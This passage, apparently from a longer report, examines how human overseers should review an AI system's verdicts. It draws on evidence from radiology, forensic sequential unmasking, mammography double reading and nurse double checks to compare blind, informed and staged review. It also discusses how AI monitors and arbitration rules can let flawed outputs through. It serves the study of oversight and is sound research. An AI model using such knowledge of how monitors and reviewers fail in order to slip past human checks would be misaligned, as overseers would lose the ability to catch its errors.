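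People moved most when the AI contradicted a judgment they were nearly certain of. Those who were unsure moved less, and those whose firm opinion the AI confirmed hardly moved at all. Someone who treated the AI as having a fixed reliability would instead move more when unsure than when nearly certain the AI was wrong. If its recommendations were right 70% of the time, "Over 21" should raise an estimate of 50% to 70%, but an estimate of 5% only to 11%. Kovach and colleagues had told about half the participants how accurate the AI was, and the pattern was the same in both groups. A mistaken AI verdict may therefore sway overseers most when they are nearly sure of the opposite.

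An overseer who discounts a good verdict loses some of its value, but this alone does little harm because the overseer still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this for a decision-maker whose only fault is giving the AI too little weight. In their experiment, they also found a second fault that does more harm.

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of each medical condition and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The experiment varied whether they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

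The experiment used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what they had seen. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the predicted probability of disease was close to zero and reduced it when the probability was in the uncertain middle range.

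To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner would give their own view and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave their own view 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. Suppose someone puts the chance of disease at 20% and then sees an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by nine. A perfect reasoner would raise their estimate to 69%, but a radiologist using these weights would raise it only to 34%.

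The more damaging mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence. The AI and the radiologist examine the same X-ray, so the same faint shadow may influence both. If the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, the AI's prediction adds much less than it seems to, and may even be a reason to lower the estimate. Suppose the AI predicts 40%, well above the usual rate of the disease. On its own, that is a reason for concern. But if the shadow were really a sign of disease, the AI would probably have given a higher figure, so 40% may be mildly reassuring to a radiologist who has seen the shadow. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

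The problem of common causes also affects how overseers interpret agreement. An overseer who overlooks the evidence they share with the first judge will take that judge's agreement as stronger confirmation than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by the expected effect of this mistake. In 25% of readings, the radiologist was still expected to move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI's prediction reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52%, the mistake could make the radiologist overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 22%, it pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses nearly cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

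The AI's prediction and the radiologist's blind report together contained more information than either one alone. On a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 and a statistical combination of the two scored 0.88. The radiologists didn't achieve that combination themselves. In the best allocation of cases that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for one common finding, radiologists would take part in at most 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

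These are averages for one algorithm published in 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. But Alex Moehring, one of the experimenters, found similarly disappointing results with fact-checkers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025).

Hospital records alone would not show any of this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists using an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, agreed with 84.1% of its positive findings and 97.2% of its negative ones. Only about 12% of diagnoses in that period were positive, so radiologists who had never looked at the tool would also have agreed with most of its negative findings. The 97.2% figure therefore does not by itself show that radiologists deferred to the tool.

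### What the wider evidence shows

The best-known synthesis of research on people working with AI may disappoint supporters of informed review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

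Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI generally did better than people without it. In the example of the two judges, the second judge might improve from 70% to 80% after seeing the first verdict and still be ten points behind the first judge. Giving the AI too little weight, as the radiologists did, could explain both the improvement and the remaining gap, but so could following the AI on the wrong cases.

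Within these averages, combinations tended to beat both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They showed losses on decisions and gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Recchia and colleagues note that the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not be inherent to combining humans and AI. But AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so the AI must now be the better judge much more often.

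A newer analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, challenges the pessimistic reading. It re-examines all 74 studies in the synthesis and finds that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Studies that told participants whether their answers had been right showed somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The studies may have differed in other ways, so an experiment is still needed to test the effect of feedback. The finding is relevant to the training argument, though, because a novice who sees an expert verdict every day and never finds out who was right may learn mainly to agree.

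### When informed review should win

When an informed overseer overturns a yes-or-no verdict, she either corrects an error or creates one. She therefore improves on the first judge only if more than half of her reversals are right. The second judge in the earlier example would fail this test if she overturned the verdict whenever she disagreed, because she would be right in only 7 cases out of 34. If missing a flaw is twice as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for overturning a "safe" verdict drops to one in three, but she would still fail. An organisation can run this test on a sample of reversals if it can establish the right answers. The test needs no blind comparison group, but it doesn't measure how many errors the overseer let through.

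Overseers are most likely to pass when they know something relevant that the first judge didn't, and can tell when it matters. The clinical history was such information. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment on people questioning a language model, and concluded that the participants' knowledge had probably contributed to their success. Some of the gains might have come from participants following a simple rule of answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't. That's a good rule, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. The advantage may last longer for knowledge of the local situation, such as what a customer asked for on the phone or what a hospital can provide.

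Informed review also has a clear advantage when the overseer is improving something rather than grading it. An editor can't correct a report without reading it, and two reports written independently can't be averaged the way two estimates can. The gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found in creative tasks are consistent with this.

For plain verdicts, informed review suits cases where someone must act immediately on the best available answer and nobody will later cite the overseer's agreement as a second opinion. A radiologist on a night shift who sees a reliable AI warning of a blood clot should take it seriously, regardless of how that affects the agreement statistics. If the AI is so reliable that she would never have good grounds to overrule it, the hospital gains nothing from her verdict and could have her review cases where the AI's confidence is low.

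## The case for judging first and seeing the earlier judgment afterwards

Staged review gives the organisation the same unaided answer as blind review, and still lets the overseer learn from the other judge. The overseer has to judge first because they can't give an unaided answer once they have seen the earlier judgment.

### What each step protects

Suppose a human rater is checking the sentence about the bridge that opened in 1932. She looks for evidence, records "inaccurate" and puts her confidence at 60%. The software locks that answer, then shows her that the AI rater chose "accurate". She may change her answer if she gives a reason, and the organisation keeps both answers.

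Because she answers first, the AI's verdict on this sentence can't influence her judgment. The confidence figure records doubts that a label alone would hide, and someone can use it later to combine the two judgments. The lock stops her from changing her answer after seeing that it differs from the AI's, which could make a disagreement look like independent agreement.

The written reason shows whether an overseer changed their answer because of evidence or because they trust the AI. "I found the opening date in the city archive" is evidence about the bridge, while "the AI is usually right" adds nothing the organisation didn't know. But if overseers must give a reason only when they change their answer, keeping the first one is easier. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment with students choosing among AI writing suggestions, avoided this by making one group justify every acceptance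 and rejection. A staged form could likewise require a reason whenever the two judgments differ, whether or not the overseer changes their answer.

Keeping the rater's first and final answers makes the AI's influence measurable. Suppose a rater checks 100 sentences and agrees with the AI on 78 before seeing its labels. She then switches to its answer on 15 of the other 22, which brings agreement to 93. Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often someone takes the AI's answer when their own was different. Here that is 15 times out of 22, or 68%. From the final answers alone, a manager would see 93% agreement and couldn't tell how much of it was the rater's own. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a workplace experiment in which workers made a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that its influence could be measured. Some annotation projects also reveal model labels late.

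### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed this procedure in detail. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed it for DNA samples that are hard to read, such as mixtures of DNA from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see it in an ambiguous sample.

Under their protocol, the analyst first interprets the sample by itself and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude someone as a contributor. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and updates her notes. The laboratory then calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population. She compares the suspect's profile with the sample only after that calculation. A case manager who knows the background controls what information she sees.

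Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with the principle but objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred, so laboratories that adopted the protocol wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues answered by citing studies of bias in other forensic fields. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, pointed out that several of those studies had tested students, and that one study of 180 mental health experts found no significant bias. He accepted that two small studies of working fingerprint experts gave some support. Keeping the analysts' first answers would partly answer Wells's objection, because a laboratory could count how often analysts changed their interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile.

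The 2008 protocol let analysts make any changes as long as they documented them. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change only makes the bias easier to spot. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits revisions. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let analysts add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It might also have analysts state their confidence at the start. The laboratory could then require an extra check, such as blind review by another examiner, when an analyst changes a high-confidence judgment, or it could forbid such changes.

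The confidence rule suits AI oversight well because the people Kovach and colleagues tested moved furthest towards the AI's view when it contradicted a judgment they were nearly certain of. If a rater was 95% sure that a sentence was inaccurate and drops that view on seeing a label, the change is worth checking. Banning such changes would probably go too far, since she may have overlooked something at first.

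According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory emphasised working in this order more partly because of its mistake over Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom it wrongly linked to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Official investigators had found that circular reasoning played a role. Fingerprint examiners now also have to deal with a computer's assessment, because software searches a database and returns a list of candidates with similarity scores. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police workflow in which examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see any candidate's print. The police are also considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, so that examiners can't tell which candidate scored highest.

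A later version of the method covers cases where there are several pieces of information to reveal. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For the bridge, that would probably mean showing the rater the AI's quotations before its explanation and label. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, cautions that it is still unclear how investigators could apply this ordering in practice.

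The forensic work also points to a weakness in staged review. Dror and colleagues list expectations built up from past cases as a separate source of bias. After seeing the AI's labels on a few hundred cases, a rater knows which labels it tends to give, and may anticipate the next one when she records her "unaided" answer. Having her judge a whole batch before seeing any of its labels would reduce this within the batch, though she would still remember the labels from earlier batches.

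### Experiments that change the order

The main experiments on whether people should judge before or after seeing the AI's answer tested older AI systems: an image classifier, statistical risk scores and a simulation. Unlike a language model, none of them could produce a long argument for its answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The researchers deliberately included a high share of images on which experts had disagreed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. An answer counted as correct if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had given it, and by that standard the AI was 94% accurate.

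| | AI shown at once | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reports a finding the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (less disputed findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (less disputed findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

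Radiologists who saw the AI's answers right away followed them more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. On the less disputed findings, their accuracy was two percentage points higher where the AI was right and four points lower where it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that showing the AI's answers right away improves accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the experiment was too small to measure differences of this size reliably.

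Clearer evidence shows that the AI's flags influenced people. The software put a red triangle beside any finding it rated with at least 60% confidence. Crossing that threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points when the triangle was visible from the start, and by 11 points when the radiologist had answered first. Those who answered first changed almost nothing after seeing the triangles, so most of their 11-point increase must have another cause, perhaps that findings above the threshold looked different. The 13-point difference between the two conditions is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24 points.

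The two groups were almost equally accurate, but the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with one another more (last row of the table). This is probably because the AI pulled them towards the same answers. If so, a panel of them would provide less independent evidence.

Experiments with the general public have had mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 online workers estimate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and 732 estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again were the most accurate group in both settings. Fogliato and colleagues call the gains marginal, and there wasn't much to gain. On a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50%" every time earns 0.75, participants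 in the court setting averaged 0.768 and the algorithm scored 0.803.

An earlier study with a similar set-up (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no difference in accuracy between the two orders. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in that earlier study were also 65% more likely to revise their answers when they had judged first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger effect, but for staged review combined with two other designs. The study showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it or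 clicked a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, 64% of the answers in the first group repeated its mistake about which ingredient to remove, compared with 48% across the three other designs. Those three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

The drop in over-reliance did not improve overall accuracy. Participants chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 57% under the other designs. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 8% to 27%. Since the totals were so close, their accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The 27% was still well below the 49% that people scored on the same questions without AI.

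*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) provides evidence that a number sways people's estimates less when they see it after background information, though the number in its experiment was not an earlier judgment. In the first study, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile and saw an implausible number either before or after some background information. Their estimates ended up about 51% of the way from that number to the truth when the number came first, and 68% when it came after the background. The paper reports a medium-sized effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.79. In a second study, with 175 people, the order mattered more when participants also had to remember a six-digit number, which suggests that busy overseers may benefit most from judging first. But nobody in the first study recorded an answer before seeing the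 number, so it tested the effect of seeing a number later, not the full procedure of judging first and seeing the earlier judgment afterwards.

### Asking for the second view

Some designs let the overseer decide whether to see another opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in the last of three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every participant saw the label from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so the extra opinion was a second piece of advice.

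In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another person's opinion alongside the AI's. They followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The second experiment, with 516 people, found much the same pattern whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. In two of its four versions, people who saw a second opinion were less accurate than those who saw only the AI's.

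The third experiment, with 336 people, put the second opinion behind a "Request" button. Only about a third of those who had the button used it. Lu and colleagues matched 31 of these users, whose second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, with similar participants who had no button. The users followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and were not significantly more likely to reject its right answers. The users' accuracy was 73% and their matches' was 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the users chose to press the button, they may also have been more careful in ways that the matching missed.

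The button for requesting a second opinion helps only if people can tell when they need one. Users asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, so they could barely tell when it was wrong. If overseers answer first and then choose whether to see the AI's verdict, someone who is confident but wrong might never ask for it. An organisation could let overseers choose when they are unsure, and show the verdict automatically when it conflicts with a confident answer.

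### Stubborn, dismissive or careless overseers

Overseers may anchor on their own first answers. The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's.

The published figures show that many of these refusals were mistakes. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's on about 11 findings in every 100, and by the panel's standard the AI was right on four more findings per 100 than they were. Since one side is right in every such disagreement, the AI must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11, or roughly two-thirds, and the radiologists on 3.5.

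The first answer may not always act as an anchor. Green and Chen's participants did best when they predicted first, and those in the 2021 study revised more. A trial has also tested whether peer reviewers anchor to their own scores. If an overseer does stick to her first answer, it at least reflects her own look at the case. Her final answer may be less accurate than it could be, but the organisation still has both original judgments and can combine them without her.

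Experts may also ignore an AI that is better than they are, as the same radiologists did, but judging first explains only a small part of that problem. The radiologists who saw the AI's judgments from the start still disagreed with it on about 9 findings in 100, and by the same arithmetic the AI was right on about 6 of those. They ignored the AI nearly as often as the radiologists who judged first.

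Answering first did seem to make radiologists less willing to ask for help. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's findings at once. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. A few individuals could have produced both gaps. An organisation can get round this problem by sending serious disagreements to arbitration automatically, so that review doesn't depend on an expert admitting doubt.

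Carelessness is harder to rule out. Overseers who know that a verdict is coming may put down anything as their first answer and start thinking only when the verdict appears. The radiologists seem to have done the opposite, since they often spent little time on the AI's answers after recording their own. But they knew they were in an experiment, and people who do the same job routinely may behave differently. The form can also encourage carelessness. In the veterinary study, every finding started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and participants left about three-quarters of the likelihoods at that setting. Some may have been sure that the finding was absent, while others may not have bothered to answer. A form with no default would keep skipped answers from looking like deliberate ones.

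A better safeguard is to give overseers a reason to take their first answers seriously. An organisation could score first answers on cases with known solutions, and treat first answers as final on a random share of cases without saying in advance which ones. It could also compare first answers with those of people who know they will never see an earlier judgment. If the overseers who expect to see one are less accurate, they are probably putting less effort into their first answers.

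### What it costs in time

Staged review needs a full unaided judgment on every case, so it can't be quicker than blind review. It's less clear whether it takes longer than informed review. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds for radiologists who answered first and 152 seconds for those who saw the AI's output from the start, but times varied so much between individuals that they could hide a real difference. Those who answered first still rated the AI's help with their speed lower, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group, and found it useful on 17% of images compared with 36%. These impressions matter because people who resent a step tend to look for ways to avoid it.

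Most of the extra time is avoidable. Suppose an overseer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or 50 hours in total. Looking at the earlier judgment for 20 seconds per case would add more than five and a half hours. If the software shows it only when it differs from hers, and that happens on 12% of cases, it would add 40 minutes. Hiding the earlier judgment when the two agree would lose little, since 65 of the 70 changes the radiologists made were on findings where they and the AI had disagreed.

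## How doctors and nurses judge when they know the first opinion

Hospitals often have a second professional repeat a colleague's work, and later tests sometimes show who was right. Medicine is therefore a good place to study how much knowing the first opinion sways the second, and whether patients end up worse off. The influence is easy to demonstrate, but harm to patients is harder to establish, partly because it depends on what happens when the two professionals disagree.

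### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Dermatopathologists diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. They often disagree about growths of pigment cells, which range from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. In the randomized trial *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore of UCLA and her colleagues tested how an earlier diagnosis affects these specialists.

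In the first phase of the study reported in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, 149 dermatopathologists each rated 18 biopsies on a five-class severity scale. At least a year later, they diagnosed the same slides again without being told that they had seen them before. This time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of the slides and told them that no earlier diagnosis was available for the rest. The two phases produced 5,322 interpretations.

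Some dermatopathologists would have changed their diagnoses between the phases anyway, so the slides without an earlier diagnosis served as the comparison. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made them 1.52 times as likely to change to a more severe one, and seeing a less severe diagnosis made them 1.38 times as likely to change to a less severe one. For example, if 20 in 100 diagnoses would have become more severe anyway, about 30 would do so after the dermatopathologist saw a more severe one.

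People were poor judges of their own susceptibility. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that 31% had said before the trial that first diagnoses did not influence them at all. More severe diagnoses still made this group 1.29 times as likely to move up, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted to some influence, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. An organisation will not learn much by asking its overseers whether the first judgment sways them.

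The earlier diagnoses came from real specialists, but the researchers chose only ones that differed from the participant's own first-phase diagnosis. This makes the trial a sensitive test of influence, since a matching diagnosis gives participants no reason to change theirs, but a poor guide to the net effect in practice. For participants who had been right the first time, any differing diagnosis was wrong and could only do harm. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made these participants 1.96 times as likely to switch to a more severe one themselves, and each such switch turned a correct answer into an error. Among participants who had been wrong, seeing a more severe diagnosis multiplied the chance of switching upwards by 1.46, and seeing a less severe one multiplied the chance of switching downwards by 1.32. Some of those switches would have been corrections.

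In a clinic, the first opinion would often match the one the second dermatopathologist would have reached alone. Seeing it might then keep her from changing a correct diagnosis, a benefit the trial could not detect. When the two opinions differ, the first may well be the better one. If the two specialists are equally good and the second defers to the first at random, her accuracy stays the same, but more of their mistakes fall on the same cases.

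Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, thinks the effects may have been large because these biopsies are so difficult. She adds that second opinions matter most in difficult cases. The investigators suspect that the trial understates the first opinion's influence, because the volunteers were all experienced and knew they were in a study.

More than 60% of the participants preferred to have the first report when giving a second opinion. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the report sometimes contains critical information and that whether to see it should depend on the case. Elmore recommends that specialists examine the sample "at least initially" without the first report. This amounts to staged review, since they could still read the report afterward.

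Hiding the first diagnosis can protect the value of a second opinion but can't add to it. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared several ways of organising reviews for 240 melanocytic skin lesions. Misclassification was lowest when every reviewer had specialist training and every lesion got a second opinion. But no strategy did much to settle disagreements about early melanomas.

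### Two readers for every mammogram

Unlike the biopsy trial, breast screening provides ordinary cases with real first opinions. After reading a woman's mammograms, each reader either clears her or recalls her for further tests. Most women do not have cancer, so a programme has to find as many cancers as it can without alarming too many healthy women.

Cooper and colleagues estimated how often second readers in England recalled women whom the first reader had already recalled. At a woman's first screen, they did so 74.7% of the time when they could see the first decision and 69.8% when the software hid it. The difference is modest, and some of the extra agreement may have been sensible, because a trained colleague's suspicion is evidence.

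Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman had no such effect. Second readers recalled about 2.3% of these women whether or not they could see the first decision. This is probably because first readers clear about 95% of women, so seeing that decision gives the second reader almost no new information.

After arbitration, programmes recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blind to the first decision and 4.16% when the second reader could see it, a difference of about 200 recalls per 100,000 women. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blind group and 20.6% in the unblinded group. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was practically the same at 82.4% and 82.6%. On these figures, showing the first decision led to some needless recalls but did not measurably cause missed cancers.

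Even the effect on recalls is uncertain, because centres differed in more than their use of blinding. Of the 43 centres, 23 almost never read blind, 14 almost always did and six mixed the two. *First* readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader would be blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although first readers had no earlier opinion to see in either case. Their gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half of the second readers' gap of 0.45, so much of the apparent effect may come from differences in staff or in the women screened.

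Cooper and colleagues also raise the possibility that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. The statistical model allowed for differences between centres and readers, and results at the six mixed centres were similar to those for the whole sample. But readers at those centres could choose when to turn blinding on, so even that comparison was not an experiment.

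A screening programme in the south of the Netherlands made a cleaner comparison between 2009 and 2011. Its radiologists alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, which removes most differences between centres. They read 87,487 mammograms, and sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the unblinded months. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer diagnosed between screening rounds. It also led to 4.4 more recalls, or about five for each extra cancer found at screening.

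### How the rule for disagreements changes the result

Blinding second readers to the first opinion was associated with fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands, and only the Dutch programme found more cancers with blinding. The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, whereas English centres send disagreements to an arbiter, who may clear her.

Suppose the first reader recalls a healthy woman whom the second reader, judging alone, would have cleared. In England, a second reader who hasn't seen the first decision would disagree with it, giving her another chance to avoid the recall. She loses that chance if the second reader sees the first decision and goes along with it. In the Dutch programme, one vote is enough to recall her, so the second reader's opinion makes no difference.

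Suppose the first reader misses a cancer that the second would have noticed without seeing the first opinion. In the Dutch programme, the second reader's objection guarantees a recall, but in England an arbiter must also agree. Blinding the second reader therefore adds recalls under the Dutch rule. Under the English rule, it mainly adds work for arbiters, who clear some of the women.

Dutch researchers tested the effect of arbitration by asking a third radiologist to judge the disagreements afterwards, in 84,927 of the examinations.

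| Rule for disagreements | Second reader | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall all | Blind | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Recall all | Sees first decision | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Third reader decides | Blind | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Third reader decides | Sees first decision | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Arbitration would have cut blinding's advantage in sensitivity from about seven percentage points to about three, because the arbiter, a third reader, cleared some women who had cancer. It would also have reversed blinding's effect on recalls, as in England. Blind reading with arbitration caught the same share of cancers as unblinded reading without it, while recalling about a fifth fewer women. These arbiters knew that no patient's care depended on their answers, so they may have been either more or less cautious than at work.

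The rule does not explain everything. Dutch sensitivity fell in the unblinded months because readers found fewer cancers, most likely because second readers were reluctant to overrule a colleague who had cleared a woman. English second readers showed no such reluctance. Perhaps a Dutch reader hesitated because her vote alone would send the woman to hospital, whereas an English reader knew that someone else would review the case first.

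The rule for settling disagreements matters in AI oversight too. If an AI monitor and a human overseer who hasn't seen the monitor's judgment disagree about whether an output is dangerous, an arbiter who usually sides with "safe" can dismiss the flaws that blinding uncovered.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, show that acting on every disagreement leads to many recalls of women without cancer. They followed 99,013 Dutch examinations in which both readers worked blind and every disagreement led to a recall. Second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had cleared, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. About one in seven of these extra recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in five of the first readers' recalls.

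The extra cancers were also more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the woman, so higher sensitivity does not translate directly into lives saved. Coolen and colleagues add that first readers might have read differently without a second reader to catch their mistakes.

### Deferring to seniority, and heeding weak warnings

How much the first reader's opinion influences the second reader also depends on who the first reader is. In the north-east of Scotland, second readers in breast cancer screening start blind but can look up the first reader's opinion and identity. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations by 81 pairs of readers there. Agreement within pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

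Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did. Agreement rose with the first reader's experience (a correlation of 0.33) and fell with the second's (−0.24). If skill alone explained this, more experience should have raised agreement equally whichever reader had it, because agreement is symmetric. The difference suggests that less experienced second readers looked at their seniors' decisions and followed them, although the records do not show which readers looked.

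Following a better reader can be sensible. de Vries and colleagues found no link between how much a pair of readers agreed and the share of women they recalled or the cancers they detected. But the readers found only 712 cancers, about nine per pair, which is too few to rule out a meaningful difference. The study also left out cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which would show what both readers had missed.

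Deference did save arbiters' time. A pair with an agreement of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with an agreement of 0.4. de Vries and colleagues suggest having newly qualified readers read second, with the first reader's opinion visible, so that they can learn from senior colleagues. That may be good training, but a programme that does it should not count their agreement as a full second opinion.

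Sometimes the first judge is less expert than the second. In the Dutch programme, the technologists who take the mammograms can warn the radiologist about anything suspicious. *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation* (Lorenz, 2021) describes a study of 109,596 women that compared radiologists who saw these warnings with radiologists who did not. Radiologists without the warnings recalled fewer women (2.1% compared with 2.4%) and found about as many cancers (6.5 per 1,000 compared with 6.4).

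The warnings therefore led to about three more recalls per 1,000 women without measurably increasing the number of cancers found. Tanya Geertse, one of the researchers, said that technologists were sometimes too sensitive and that some radiologists had complained about it. Radiologists who knew this still seem to have recalled more women because of the warnings. An AI monitor that raises many false alarms could have the same effect on a human investigator.

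The programme kept the warnings, but radiologists now read the images first. They then see any warning and may change their decision. Experiments with AI advice have also tested this order. Geertse said research was still needed to show whether the new procedure gives better results.

### Double checks on medicines

Nurses in many hospitals check each other's work before giving a patient a drug. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the chart without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, which is a form of informed review, the first nurse shares information, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams of morphine".

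Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them and explained in detail how to do it. Nurses independently checked only 36 of those doses, or 1%. They did a primed check on 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none on the rest.

The observers compared what nurses gave with the patients' charts, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Where policy required double checks, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. Double checks still showed no significant benefit after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

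This does not prove that priming made the checks useless, because independent checks were too rare to compare with primed ones. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which policy didn't require it, and those had fewer errors than similar unchecked doses (29 per 100 compared with 37). Nearly all of these voluntary checks were primed too. But nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, or when they had time to do the job properly.

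The finding about compliance is firmer and probably more useful. A written rule requiring blind review did not make the reviews blind, because two busy people beside the same patient naturally talk to each other. Using software to hide the first judgment is more reliable than telling reviewers to ignore it.

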